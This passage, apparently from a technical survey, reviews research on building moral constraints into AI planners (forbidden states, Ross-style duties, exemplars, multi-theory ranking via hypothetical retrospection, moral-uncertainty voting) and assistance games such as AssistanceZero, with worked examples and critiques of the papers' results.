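Here π(s) is the action that the policy chooses in state s. The policy may never choose an action that has any chance of leading to a forbidden state, so even a one-in-a-billion risk rules an action out. In terms of occupancy measures, the constraint is T(s, a, f) μ(s, a) = 0.

The second theory comes from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that we have several basic duties, called prima facie duties, which can conflict. The planner's version has a set of duties, a penalty φ(δ, s) for neglecting duty δ in state s, and a tolerance τ. It requires that

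Σ d(s) J(s) ≤ τ, where J(s) = Σ T(s, π(s), s′) [Σ φ(δ, s′) + J(s′)]

The inner sum covers the duties neglected in s′, so J(s) is the total penalty the agent can expect from state s onwards. The tolerance is the maximum expected total penalty the agent may incur by neglecting its duties.

This definition doesn't discount later penalties, but the solver's constraint does, because it uses discounted occupancy measures. If γ is 0.9, neglecting a duty after ten steps uses up only 35% as much of the tolerance as neglecting it at the start. A long journey can therefore include much more neglect than the definition allows.

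Virtue ethics judges an act by whether a virtuous person would do it. The planner's version takes a set of trajectories, which record what moral exemplars did, and permits an action in a state only if some exemplar took that action in that state. The planner may copy different exemplars in different states, and the combination can be harmful. Suppose one carer always gives the man his tablets at breakfast and another always gives them at lunch. If the state doesn't record whether he has had them, a robot could copy the first carer in the morning and the second at noon, and give him a double dose.

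The paper gives an upper limit on the computations needed to evaluate each constraint. The last column applies these limits to a model with 1,000 states and five actions:

| Framework | Upper limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden states | 2 × states × actions × forbidden states | 100,000, with 10 forbidden states |
| Duties | 3 × states² × actions × duties + 1 | 30,000,001, with 2 duties |
| Exemplars | states × actions × (1 + 3 × longest trajectory × trajectories) | 75,005,000, with 100 trajectories of 50 steps |

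At a billion computations per second, each of these takes less than a tenth of a second. All three limits are polynomial in the number of states, but the number of states doubles with every added yes-or-no fact. With thirty facts, checking ten forbidden states takes under two minutes, but handling two duties could take up to about 1,100 years. The linear program would have more than five billion unknowns. A moral constraint of this kind therefore makes a small planning problem only slightly harder, but it doesn't make a large one manageable.

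### What the simulated car did

Svegliato and colleagues tested the frameworks on a simulated car in a small city. At each location the car picks a road, observes whether pedestrian traffic is light (probability 0.8) or heavy (0.2), and then drives at 10 mph below the speed limit, at the limit or 10 mph above it. The limits are 25, 45 and 75 mph, and the reward depends only on how long the journey takes. The table gives the price of morality on three journeys, as a percentage of the value achieved by a car with no moral rule:

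| Rule | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden: speeding | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Forbidden: speeding, and normal speed in heavy traffic | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Duties, tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Duties, tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Duties, tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Exemplars: cautious | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Exemplars: cautious and proactive | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

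The car with no moral rule drives at 10 mph over the limit everywhere, however many pedestrians there are, so most of the added travel time in the second row comes from obeying the speed limit. Compared with a car that obeys the limit, one that also slows down for pedestrians takes only about 6% longer on each journey.

The proactive exemplars avoid highways and places full of students, which nearly doubles the travel time of the second journey compared with no rule. These results don't fit the paper's own definition, which permits an action if any exemplar took it. Under that definition, adding exemplars can only permit more actions, so travel time should fall or stay the same. The simulation must have required the car to be both cautious and proactive.

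In the duties framework, the car has a duty to drive smoothly, which it neglects by going slowly in light traffic, and a duty to drive carefully, which it neglects by speeding or by driving at normal speed in heavy traffic. With a tolerance of 9, it sometimes drives too fast on the first road, Gray Street, but not later on Sunrise Highway. This may be because speeding saves more time on slower roads. It saves 41 seconds on a mile of road with a 25 mph limit, but less than 6 seconds on a mile with a 75 mph limit. If the penalty for each is the same, the planner would choose to speed along one mile of city street over seven miles of highway, although pedestrians are more likely on the city street.

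The model has no state in which the car hits anybody. Its rules limit speed and choice of road because these affect danger, but the simulation doesn't measure how much danger the rules prevent, so it can't show whether they justify the 21% loss. The paper also doesn't report the driving model's number of states or solving time, although both must be small.

### Seven developers

One argument for separate rules is that people make fewer mistakes with them. Svegliato and colleagues tested this on seven experts in planning and robotics who knew MDPs but not ethics. Each received the driving model and a set of moral requirements. The car could speed in light traffic, or drive at normal speed in heavy traffic, at most once on average, and could never speed in heavy traffic. The experts had to enforce these requirements once by changing the reward function and once by filling in the duties framework,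 in random order.

With the framework, all seven produced policies that met the requirements and were as fast as the rule allowed. With the reward function, most policies either broke the rule or were slower than necessary. The framework also took less time, 24 minutes on average compared with 45.

Seven people is a small sample, but a result of seven out of seven is hard to attribute to luck. A better reason for caution is that the requirement suited the framework. A tolerance is a limit on the average number of violations, so a developer can enter the requirement directly. With a reward function, she can only set a penalty for each violation, and has to search for a penalty that produces an average of about one violation. A requirement such as "save a minute only if the added risk is below one in a million" might have favoured the reward function. The experts also received the moral requirements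 ready-made, so the study measured how well they could encode rules, not choose them.

### Rules about other people's welfare

*Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* (Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, 2021) adds a model of other people's interests, which none of these rules contains. There is one model for each member of the moral community, the philosophers' term for everyone whose interests count. Each member has a set of possible states, each state has a value for that member, and the agent has estimates of how its actions change those states.

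They use these models to write three more rules. Under act utilitarianism, the agent must choose an action whose expected total value for everyone is within τ of the highest available. Under the Golden Rule, it may not lower anyone's expected value by more than τ. The last rule adapts John Rawls's veil of ignorance, the idea of choosing as if you didn't know your own position in society. The agent's value must be within τ of the value for anyone whose situation is the same except for certain "veiled" facts, such as which lane each driver is in.

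The first paper suggested that utilitarianism might need a nonlinear constraint, which would make the program harder to solve. The new version avoids this by computing in advance which actions fall short in each state and setting their occupancy measures to zero. The calculation stays simple because it covers only the next step and treats everyone's values as fixed.

A more faithful version could also be linear, because total expected welfare is a sum over states and actions, weighted by how often they occur. One linear program could find the highest achievable total, and a second could require the policy to come within τ of it. The state would have to describe everybody, though, and versions of utilitarianism that give extra weight to equality may still need nonlinear constraints.

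Nashed and colleagues tried their rules on a road where two lanes merge into one. A car with right of way can let another car in or keep going, and every car loses a point for each step it waits. A selfish car never lets anyone in. The table shows which tolerances produce which behaviour, considering only policies without random choices:

| Rule | No policy possible | Always lets others in | Depends on the state | Never lets others in |
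|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | – | Below 1.8 | 1.8 to 3.8 | 3.8 or more |
| Golden Rule | – | – | Below 0.48 | 0.48 or more |
| Golden Rule, with a risk of accidents | Below 0.5 | – | – | 0.5 or more |
| Veil of ignorance, lanes veiled | Below 1.69 | – | – | 1.69 or more |

In the last two rows, the rule never makes the car more considerate, because either no policy satisfies it or the selfish policy does. If a designer raises the tolerance from 0.49 to 0.5, the car goes from being unable to drive to driving as if there were no rule.

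The authors call a system "unrealizable" if no policy satisfies its rule. They regard this possibility as a benefit because it gives developers a reason to ask whether a machine should be doing the job at all, whereas the utilitarian rule always permits some policy, however bad the options are. This is a good argument while the system is still in the laboratory, but it is less helpful when a moving car meets a situation nobody modelled. If no policy is allowed, the car has no instruction for what to do next, and doing nothing may be the most dangerous choice.

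Nashed and colleagues also tested an agent whose model of its effect on others is uninformative, so that every outcome for them looks equally likely. The utilitarian car then never lets anyone in, even at a tolerance of zero. It still satisfies its constraint, because all actions are equally good for others in its model. A policy can therefore be proven to obey a moral rule without benefiting the other people on the road.

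The program produced a policy in less than a second for a problem with about 100 states and four members of the community. The largest timing tests had 14 cars with over 1,700 states each. The paper calculates that applying the utilitarian rule to a problem of that size could take up to almost three weeks at a billion computations per second. The real times were far shorter because most changes of state are impossible and the program can skip them.

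Developers can also save time by modelling fewer people, or by modelling them in less detail. Nashed and colleagues argue that this should be treated as an approximation with an expected loss, not as a simplification of the problem. Their example is a meal planner that considers only nutrition. The best menu in its model may still be wrong for a user who has allergies, religious dietary restrictions, a budget and children to feed. Mathematicians can often work out how far an approximate solver falls short, but nobody has a comparable theory for what a designer leaves out of the model. The lane-merging model itself leaves out cyclists, pedestrians and road workers.

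### Whether the frameworks deserve their names

The authors call all their frameworks simplified and say that they may not capture every nuance of the theories. In some cases the frameworks omit much more than nuance. The authors' software library, *morality*, is available from npm, a public collection of programs. The sample code on its npm page creates a divine command theory from the list 0, 4, 10, which are the numbers of three grid squares that the agent may not enter. The framework records only which states are forbidden and leaves out the theory's account of why acts are wrong, so a parking regulation could be encoded in the same way.

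In the driving results, virtue ethics with the cautious exemplars and divine command theory with the longer list of forbidden states reduce the planner's performance by the same amount on every journey. The exemplars drive at the speed limit in light traffic and slowly in heavy traffic, which are also the fastest speeds the list allows. Despite their different names, the two theories recommend the same driving here because the programmers gave them the same content.

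A follower of Ross would object to the penalties. Ross thought that people have to judge in each case which duty matters more, whereas the framework fixes the weights in advance. Virtue ethicists could complain that the framework permits no action in a state that no exemplar has visited, even though a good person is most useful as a guide in unfamiliar situations. Its version of the Golden Rule is a rule against making others worse off, since it ignores how the agent would like to be treated.

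Some moral distinctions are hard to express as rules about states. The doctrine of double effect holds that causing harm can be permissible as a side effect of doing good, but not as a means to it. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) points out that a standard POMDP treats each state as a single unit, so a program cannot separate an action's good effects from its bad ones. It suggests describing states by a set of variables instead. Even then, a list of forbidden states could not distinguish a plan that harms people as a means from one that harms the same people as a side effect.

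The frameworks are still useful when described more plainly as a ban, a budget and a set of examples. These are three ways to restrict a machine, and an engineer may want any of them. In *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems* (2020), an earlier short paper by the same team, a robot crosses a simulated library with duties to be quiet and to keep its distance from people. It takes a longer route, which reduces its performance on the task by 15.2%. People can see that this is better behaviour without a theory of ethics. But a buyer who hears that a car "complies with virtue ethics" may expect more than it can do. Svegliato and colleagues recommend that manuals state what the rules leave out, such as wildlife on the road. They also warn developers not to choose an ethical system because it is easy to implement.

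### Rules written in logic

Many ordinary rules are about the order of events, which is hard to express as a list of states. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give the example of a home care robot that must help with medication, a shower and breakfast. The quickest order may not be the right one, because breakfast usually follows the shower and the tablets follow breakfast, except on fasting days. Makarova and Abbas write such rules in a logic of probability and time. A rule might require the robot to have at least a 0.85 probability of reaching its goal without entering a hazard.

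Makarova and Abbas note that some common goals cannot be expressed as a single reward. Some members of Abel's team, which had argued for using reinforcement learning to solve ethical dilemmas, helped establish this result. In Makarova and Abbas's approach, the reward describes only the robot's mission. Their logic defines an obligation as whatever would be true if the agent acted optimally according to some moral utility function, but the method uses the moral rule directly, so that function never has to be specified.

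The algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the rule. It then goes through the states one at a time and looks for a different action that would increase the reward while keeping the probability of success high enough. It stops when no single change helps. The result may be only a local optimum, so changing two actions together could still give a much better policy. Using the richer language for rules therefore means losing the guarantee of a global optimum that a linear program provides.

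In a test with six states, the best permitted policy was worth 78.71, but the algorithm stopped at one worth 26.03. Adding random changes helped it avoid getting stuck, though for a rule about avoiding a hazard, even the best setting reached the best policy in only 42 of 100 runs. Makarova and Abbas knew the best policy because the six-state model has at most 15,625 policies without random choices, few enough for a computer to try them all. Their algorithm took between about 0.05 and 0.15 seconds on the two test models, which had four and six states. It is hard to tell from these times how it would perform on a problem with too many policies to try them all.

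They also offer a proof that the algorithm never breaks its rule, but the proof seems to have a gap. Suppose a robot must reach its goal safely with a probability of at least 0.5. It gets safely to a junction 60% of the time, and from there a careful route is always safe while a faster one is safe 60% of the time. The careful policy succeeds with a probability of 0.6. When the algorithm considers the junction, it checks only that the faster route's probability of success from that point is at least 0.5. The route passes this check, so the algorithm switches to it. The probability of success from the start is then 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, which breaks the rule. Checking the whole policy after each change would fix this.

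### When the car cannot see everything

In all these models, the agent knows its current state. Pedestrian traffic in the simulated city is random, but the car observes it before choosing a speed. Svegliato and colleagues mention POMDPs as an option for tasks with hidden facts, and Makarova and Abbas leave them to future work. *Enhancing Safety and Trustworthiness for Autonomous Agents Under Uncertain Effects* (2024), a doctoral thesis, plans routes with a POMDP that includes a model of how much people trust an automated car. But it balances several planning goals and does not impose a moral rule.

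Strict prohibitions can rule out reasonable driving when relevant facts are hidden from the car. Suppose a car may never drive at normal speed with a child in its path. A child could be standing behind any parked van, and the probability the car assigns to this will be small but never zero. The rule about forbidden states then bans normal speed on every street with parked vans. A human driver would slow down a little and watch the gap, which reduces the risk without removing it.

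The designer can allow a small probability of violating a moral rule instead of requiring zero, as in a chance constraint. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) does this for agents that learn, by permitting any sequence of actions along which the agent remains "sufficiently unlikely" to violate a moral constraint. Somebody has to decide how unlikely is sufficient, which is the main moral question when a child may be behind a van.

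The linear program also becomes much larger, because an exact version needs unknowns for each history instead of each state. Three actions and two observations produce about 60 million histories after ten steps. A planner would have to approximate the solution, and could then only estimate whether its policy obeys the rule.

When the facts are uncertain, a strict rule may forbid every policy, so a planner that has to act needs a way to compare policies that all break a rule. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) ranks policies by how unacceptable they are, then chooses the one with the lowest cost among the least unacceptable.

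## The lost insulin: one plan judged by several moral theories

Simon Kolker, Louise Dennis, Ramon Fraga Pereira and Mengwei Xu designed the planner in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* for machines whose owners, regulators and users disagree about which moral theory is right. They test it on a case the philosopher Jules Coleman discussed. Hal is diabetic and has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. Without it, he will probably die before his next delivery. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to enter her house and take it, and she may need it herself.

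### A decision problem with several theories

A multi-moral MDP replaces the single reward function of an MDP with a set of moral theories and a ranking of them. Each theory has its own record of what matters, which need not be a number. It also has a rule for combining that record over time and across uncertain outcomes, and a rule for deciding which of two records is better.

A utilitarian theory might count each death as −10. In the small version of the case, if Hal steals the insulin, both people live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1. Stealing therefore has an expected value of −1.5 − 1.5 − 2, or −5. Under a theory that forbids stealing, all that matters is whether a plan breaks the law, and a plan with any chance of breaking the law counts as breaking it.

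A higher-ranked theory overrides the ones below it, but theories may tie. The ranking is a coarse way to express moral uncertainty, because a designer can only rank a theory first or let it tie with its rival, whether they are 60% or 99% confident in it.

The researchers allow only policies without random choices, partly because they think randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions.

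### Looking back from each outcome

When theories tie and disagree, the planner uses hypothetical retrospection, a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. The person deciding imagines each way things could turn out and asks, looking back from that outcome, whether the decision was a mistake given what was known when it was made.

Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, explain hypothetical retrospection with Hansson's example of a choice between an apple and a coin toss for a holiday in Hawaii. Someone who loses the toss gets nothing, but can still defend the choice because an even chance of the holiday was far better than an apple. Someone who took the apple passed up that chance and has no such defence, so the procedure recommends the toss. The recommendation does not depend on how the person would feel, since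 people often regret things they could not have foreseen.

In the program, an outcome of one plan is open to objection under a moral theory if another plan has a possible outcome that is better by that theory's standards, and if that other plan was also expected to do better by those standards from the start. The second condition means that a reasonable gamble is not faulted just because it ends badly.

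Kolker and colleagues first tried this on single decisions, with an automated library. A student logs in the night before a test, and the library can tell from other students' loans that one book is very useful. The student passes with probability 0.54 if the library recommends the book and 0.3 if it says nothing. Under a theory that counts only whether the student passes, the library should recommend the book. The researchers then add a rule against using students' data in this way. Recommending the book breaks this rule whatever the result, while saying nothing is wrong under the first theory only if the student fails, which happens 70% of the time, so the library says nothing.

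Even a book that guaranteed a pass would not have changed this, because silence would still be at fault 70% of the time and recommending the book 100% of the time. So if a plan is certain to break a rule, no benefit can outweigh that unless the alternative is certain to be at fault too.

### The small version: Hal waits

The small insulin problem lasts two hours. If Hal waits, he dies with probability 0.6 each hour, so he survives until the delivery with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The two tied theories are the utilitarian one and the absolute rule against stealing. Under the utilitarian theory, waiting is worth −8.4, so stealing is better.

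| Plan | Outcome | Probability | Which theory faults it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Hal lives | 0.16 | Neither |
| Wait | Hal dies in the first hour | 0.60 | Utilitarian |
| Wait | Hal dies in the second hour | 0.24 | Utilitarian |
| Steal | Both live | 0.60 | No stealing |
| Steal | Only Hal dies | 0.15 | No stealing |
| Steal | Only Carla dies | 0.15 | No stealing |
| Steal | Both die | 0.10 | No stealing |

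The utilitarian theory doesn't fault stealing even when both people die, because stealing was the better bet. A plan's non-acceptability is the total probability of its faulted outcomes. Waiting has 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84 and stealing has 1.0, so Hal waits. (The formula in the paper counts an outcome again for every alternative outcome that shows it up, which would give stealing 3.0. The worked example counts it once, and waiting wins either way.)

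As in the library, the size of the benefit doesn't affect the decision. If stealing were certain to save both people, it would still have a non-acceptability of 1.0. If waiting had a 99% chance of killing Hal each hour, it would have a non-acceptability of 0.9999, and he should still wait. The decision does depend on how the theories are ranked. Hal steals if the utilitarian theory ranks first, because the other theory's objection is then blocked. If the rule against stealing ranks first, he waits, and there is no objection under any theory.

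### The larger version: Hal steals

The experiment used a longer version of the story. The delivery is 200 minutes away, divided into 20 ten-minute steps, and Hal dies with probability 0.6 at each step without insulin. On the way to Carla's house, he has a 0.2 chance of being arrested and forced to wait. Once inside, he searches for the insulin and can leave money for it. A large sum covers the loss with probability 0.7, and a small one with 0.1. After the theft, Carla dies with probability 0.1 at each step.

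The theories also differ. In one, only Hal's welfare counts, and in another, only Carla's does. Some runs add the rule against stealing or a milder rule that allows stealing with compensation.

| Theories and ranking | Plan | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla tied | Steal | 0.109 |
| Carla first, then Hal | Wait | 0 |
| Hal first, then Carla | Steal | 0 |
| Hal, Carla and no stealing, all tied | Steal | 0.237 |
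| Hal and compensation tied, then Carla | Steal and leave the large sum | 0.147 |

Hal now steals unless Carla's welfare ranks first, even when the rule against stealing ties with the other theories. The theories, the risks and the timing all changed together, so the new result does not establish that a more detailed model corrected a mistake in a simpler one.

The new theories alone don't explain the reversal. If the small version used Hal's welfare, Carla's welfare and the rule against stealing, all tied, Hal would still wait. The non-acceptability of waiting would remain 0.84, while stealing would have 1.0 for breaking the rule and another 0.25 for Carla's possible death.

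In the small version, Hal steals at the first step, so he breaks the rule in every outcome. In the larger version, he has to avoid arrest and survive two steps before he can take anything, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.128. Otherwise, he is dead or under arrest before he can break the rule. Adding the rule therefore raises the non-acceptability of stealing by exactly 0.128, from 0.109 to 0.237. Waiting in this version has a survival chance of about one in 91 million, so its non-acceptability is practically 1.

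The rule against stealing therefore has less force when the thief is less likely to succeed. This is odd for an absolute prohibition, and it makes the plan depend on how the risk of death is adjusted for the length of a step. The researchers shortened the step from an hour to ten minutes but kept the risk at 0.6 per step. If they had kept it at 0.6 per hour, the risk per step would be about 0.14. Theft would then be much more likely to save Hal, since he would live long enough to steal the insulin 59% of the time. But with all three theories tied, the non-acceptability of theft would rise to about 1.09, compared with 0.95 for waiting, so he should wait instead.

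The paper attributes the 0.109 to the chance that Hal dies despite the theft, which would give reason to fault the decision. This doesn't fit the paper's own definition, because no other plan gives Hal a better chance, so there is no reason to fault stealing under the theory about his welfare. The figure does match the probability that Carla dies, 0.128 × (1 − 0.9¹⁸) ≈ 0.109.

The two plans' outcomes are also much closer than their scores. Stealing raises Hal's chance of survival by about 13 percentage points and lowers Carla's by about 11. Yet waiting scores nearly 1 and stealing 0.109, because the method counts Hal's death at home against waiting every time, although stealing would have saved him only about one time in eight. Suppose that Hal was certain to die if he waited, and that stealing had a 1% chance of saving him and a 50% chance of killing Carla. If their interests ranked equally,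 waiting would score 1 and stealing 0.5, so Hal should steal according to this method. A theory that added up both people's welfare would clearly favor waiting.

### When the task sets a limit on morality

The researchers also let a designer add an ordinary goal, a cost for each step and a budget. They interpret the budget as how much the agent may spend on morality before it reaches its goal. Without a limit, an ethical investment program might give to charity until its owner was bankrupt. The planner discards every policy whose expected cost is over the budget, then chooses the remaining policy with the lowest non-acceptability, using cost to break ties.

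The goal is for Hal to have insulin, each step costs 1, and the budget is 18.5. Waiting at home for all 20 steps costs 20, so the planner must discard that policy. When Carla's welfare is the only moral theory, the planner picks whichever policy within the budget is best for her, but that policy still involves taking her insulin some of the time. Adding the absolute rule against stealing changes nothing, and the non-acceptability is 0 in both runs.

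A score of 0 here means only that no policy within the budget was better. The self-driving car's planner put the moral rule before the task, but a budget puts the task first, so a policy can break an absolute rule and still score a perfect 0.

### Finding the candidates, then letting them argue

The first of the algorithm's two stages finds the undominated policies. One policy dominates another if it is better under at least one theory and worse under none. In the small version, Hal could wait an hour and then steal if he is still alive. Under the utilitarian theory, that policy is worth −8, compared with −5 for stealing at once. Both policies break the law, so the planner can drop the one that waits.

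This planner stores a set of values for each state at each time, one for each way of acting that might still be undominated, whereas a standard planner stores only the best value. It starts from Hal's present situation and uses a heuristic to roughly estimate the value of situations it has not yet examined. It then explores further, revises the earlier values and removes dominated ones, until nothing changes. A good heuristic should let it skip large parts of the problem.

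In the second stage, the program traces every course of events that each remaining policy could produce. It then compares the policies' outcomes under each theory and selects the policy with the lowest non-acceptability.

The larger insulin problem has 286 combinations of state and time. The first stage left eight candidate policies, or four with a budget. On a 2020 MacBook Air with 8 GB of memory, the average time over five runs ranged from 52 to 77 milliseconds in one version of the paper and from 44 to 59 in the conference version, depending on the set of theories. Runs with more theories generally took longer.

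The heuristic let the program skip few of the 286 combinations. The program explored 243 of them, about 85%, without a budget, and 271, or 95%, with one. It also revised many of them repeatedly, making 2,472 updates without a budget. A planner that worked backwards from the last step would have made 286, one for each combination. Some of the program's updates probably took less computation than a full one, but the experiment provides no evidence that the search outperforms the simpler method on this problem.

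Larger problems could take much longer to solve, because the program has to combine sets of values. Suppose an action can lead to five different states and each has eight undominated values. Any of those values could belong to the best overall plan, so the program has to try all 8⁵, or 32,768, combinations for that action at that moment. It can then remove the dominated results, but it will tend to remove fewer as theories are added, because one policy is less likely to be at least as good as another by every theory.

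The second stage also grows. If each of 20 steps can turn out in two ways, a single policy can lead to up to 1,048,576 courses of events. Eight policies form 28 pairs, so if each policy had 1,000 morally different outcomes, each theory would have to compare 28 million pairs of outcomes.

The researchers expect the algorithm's running time and memory use to grow exponentially, and recommend it for small problems that deserve close ethical scrutiny. They suggest looking only a few steps ahead, or sampling the possible courses of events, though sampling would bring back the problem of rare harms. Other planners with several objectives save time by keeping a smaller set of candidate policies, but the researchers warn that this set might leave out the policy with the lowest non-acceptability.

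### Adding up the theories, or letting them vote

A designer can avoid most of this work by weighting each theory's values by the credence in that theory, as the firefighting robot did, and using the sum as an ordinary reward. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, point out that this requires the theories to share a common scale. Otherwise, a theory whose values are expressed in millionths of a unit would get a million times too much influence.

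They use versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading for a group of people. In one, the agent can push a large man in front of it, divert it towards two other people, or do nothing. If there are five people on the main track, the two theories value the options as follows:

| Theory | Push the man | Divert the trolley | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −5 |
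| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

With equal credences, the weighted sums are −2.5, −1.5 and −2.5, so the agent diverts the trolley. It would do nothing if the deontological values were ten times larger, and push the man if they were ten times smaller. Deontology ranks the options in the same order at all three scales, and the theory provides no basis for choosing a scale.

The insulin case has the same problem. With equal credences in the utilitarian theory and the rule against stealing, Hal should steal in the small version if a theft counts for less than 3.4, about a third of a death. A follower of the absolute rule would deny that any number of thefts equals a death, or the reverse, though many people would find the comparison easy.

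Ecoffet and Lehman therefore look for methods that give each theory influence in proportion to its credence, whatever scale it uses. They train their agents by reinforcement learning, but a planner could use the same ideas. Their first method, Nash voting, gives each theory the same budget of votes for a whole run. At each step, each theory casts some of its votes for or against each action, the program multiplies them by the theory's credence, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. Each theory's voting strategy is learned in competition with the others.

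This competition can produce bad results. In a single trolley problem, each theory spends its entire budget on the action it ranks highest, so the theory with the higher credence wins whether two or two hundred people are on the track. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row without knowing how serious the second would be, the theories learned to save some votes if the first was minor. In the three-way problem above, the agent almost never diverted the trolley, although that is the obvious compromise.

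Their second method, variance voting, rescales each theory's values so that every theory has the same spread across the available actions, averaged over the situations the agent meets. It doesn't allow tactical voting. In the three-way problem with equal credences, the agent diverts the trolley under this method, and multiplying one theory's values by ten doesn't change that choice.

But adding an option that both theories rank last can change the result. Suppose the agent can only divert the trolley towards one person or let it hit five. Utilitarianism values these options at −1 and −5, and deontology values them at −1 and 0. The agent's credence is 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. If we rescale each theory's values within this one decision, the agent diverts the trolley. Now suppose the agent can also press a button that causes a catastrophe, which utilitarianism values at −300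 and deontology at −10. The −300 stretches the utilitarian scale so much that the difference between one victim and five almost disappears, and the agent lets the trolley hit the five.

Ecoffet and Lehman don't think a better formula would remove every such fault. They cite Arrow's theorem, a result about elections, which implies that a voting method without random choices must break at least one of three conditions: no single theory always decides, the agent never picks an option that every theory considers worse than another, and irrelevant options don't change the result. Variance voting breaks the third. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting breaks the second, but have no proof.

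| Method | What the designer supplies | What it treats as comparable | Main computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Credences and a common scale | Amounts of value | One ordinary planning problem |
| Nash voting | Credences | Votes from equal budgets | A competition between theories, which may never settle |
| Variance voting | Credences | Values rescaled to the same spread | Values for every theory, recalculated as the policy changes |
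| Hypothetical retrospection | A ranking | Probabilities of being at fault | All undominated policies and comparisons of their outcomes |

The weighted sum takes by far the least computation, since each extra theory only adds a term to the reward. Nash voting is hard to train, and Ecoffet and Lehman often struggled to reach a stable result. Variance voting reached one in their experiments, though they constructed an example where it can't. Both voting methods let a designer change the credences after training.

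Hypothetical retrospection also puts the theories on a common scale, even though outcomes are assessed separately by each theory's own standards. Non-acceptability adds the faults together, so a 10% chance of a fault under one theory for a theft counts as much as a 10% chance of a fault under another for a death. A designer who uses the method accepts this scale without choosing the numbers. This may be reasonable where nobody can agree on how bad a theft is. If people can agree, even roughly, a weighted sum uses that information and is much easier to compute.

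### What Hal could find out

Like the driving models, the insulin problem is an MDP, so it has no hidden facts. Whether Carla can spare her insulin is presumably settled before the theft, but the model treats it as a chance outcome of the theft.

A POMDP could treat whether Carla can spare the insulin as a hidden fact and let Hal ask her. Suppose that in the small version he can ask without delay, and that she answers truthfully and gives him the insulin if she can spare it. With probability 0.75 she can, and Hal then has a 20% chance of dying, for an expected value of −2. Otherwise he waits, for an expected value of −8.4. The plan's expected value is 0.75 × (−2) + 0.25 × (−8.4), or −3.6. This is better than the −5 for stealing, and Hal takes nothing without permission, so the plan is acceptable under both theories. To find such plans in general, the first stage would have to keep a set of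 undominated values for every belief Hal might come to hold, instead of one set for every state.

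## A Minecraft assistant that plans with a hidden human goal

Hal could ask Carla whether she can spare her insulin, but an assistant often has to work out what somebody wants by watching them. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained a program to do this in Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things out of blocks. Only the player knows which house to build. Earlier studies of such assistants had fewer than 20 possible goals, while this one has more than 10⁴⁰⁰. Its results are the strongest evidence so far that planning with a hidden human objective can work on a large problem.

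### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a human and an assistant act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which represents what the human wants and is known only to the human. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) studied these problems as "hidden-goal MDPs" in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, and *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) recast them as a game between two cooperating players.

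For a fixed model of how the human behaves, the assistant's problem is a POMDP. The model, π(a | s, θ), gives the probability that a human who wants θ will take action a in state s. The human then becomes part of the environment, like the weather. The hidden part of the state is θ, and the assistant's evidence about it is what the human does. Since θ never changes, Bayes' rule takes a simple form:

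b′(θ) = π(a | s, θ) b(θ) / Σ π(a | s, g) b(g)

The sum runs over all possible goals g. Suppose a player is equally likely to want a stone house or a wooden one. Her next block is stone 80% of the time if she wants stone, and 10% of the time if she wants wood. After one stone block, the assistant's belief in a stone house is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. This belief depends on the two percentages, as the care robot's belief depended on the sensor's error rates, so the assistant will misread the player if the percentages are wrong.

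Fern and colleagues proved that the assistant's planning problem is PSPACE-complete even when the human's goal is the only hidden fact, the goal never changes, and each action has only one possible result. This is because the human's behaviour can supply all the randomness of an ordinary POMDP. But they point out that the hard cases in their proof are strange, in that the human's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help.

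They also describe an easier class of problems, in which the human acts sensibly, accepts useful help and loses nothing from useless help. In these problems, an assistant that never looks ahead does nearly as well as one that knows the goal, missing at most three chances to help on average when there are eight equally likely goals.

The problem is much larger if the planner also has to choose the human's behaviour, because it must then select a rule that gives the human's action under each goal. With three human actions and ten goals there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, such rules, and the planner has to combine each one with each of the assistant's actions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) concludes that exact methods can solve only very small games this way. The 2016 paper also describes programming both players as "clearly infeasible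 in reality".

### The building game

The game is played on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and each location holds one of ten block types, counting air. A player can wait, move, place a block or break one. Laidlaw and colleagues count over 20,000 possible actions. That figure seems to include giving blocks to the other player, which this version of the game doesn't need. Without those actions, there are about 12,000. Most are impossible at any given moment, because players can reach only nearby blocks.

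Distinguishing 10⁴⁰⁰ goals would take about 1,330 yes-or-no facts. The definition of the reward makes this many goals manageable. The reward for an action is the reduction in the number of blocks that someone must place or break to finish the house, so a correct action earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1. (The paper's formula has the subtraction reversed.) Because the reward is a sum over separate blocks, the assistant needs only the probability of each block type at each location, which is 11,000 numbers, rather than a probability for every possible house. These numbers would not be enough if, for example, a roof counted only when it reached every wall.

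### Why ordinary policy learning failed

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning that makes actions more likely if they led to high rewards. An agent trained with PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the goal, but an assistant trained the same way gave no help when the goal was hidden.
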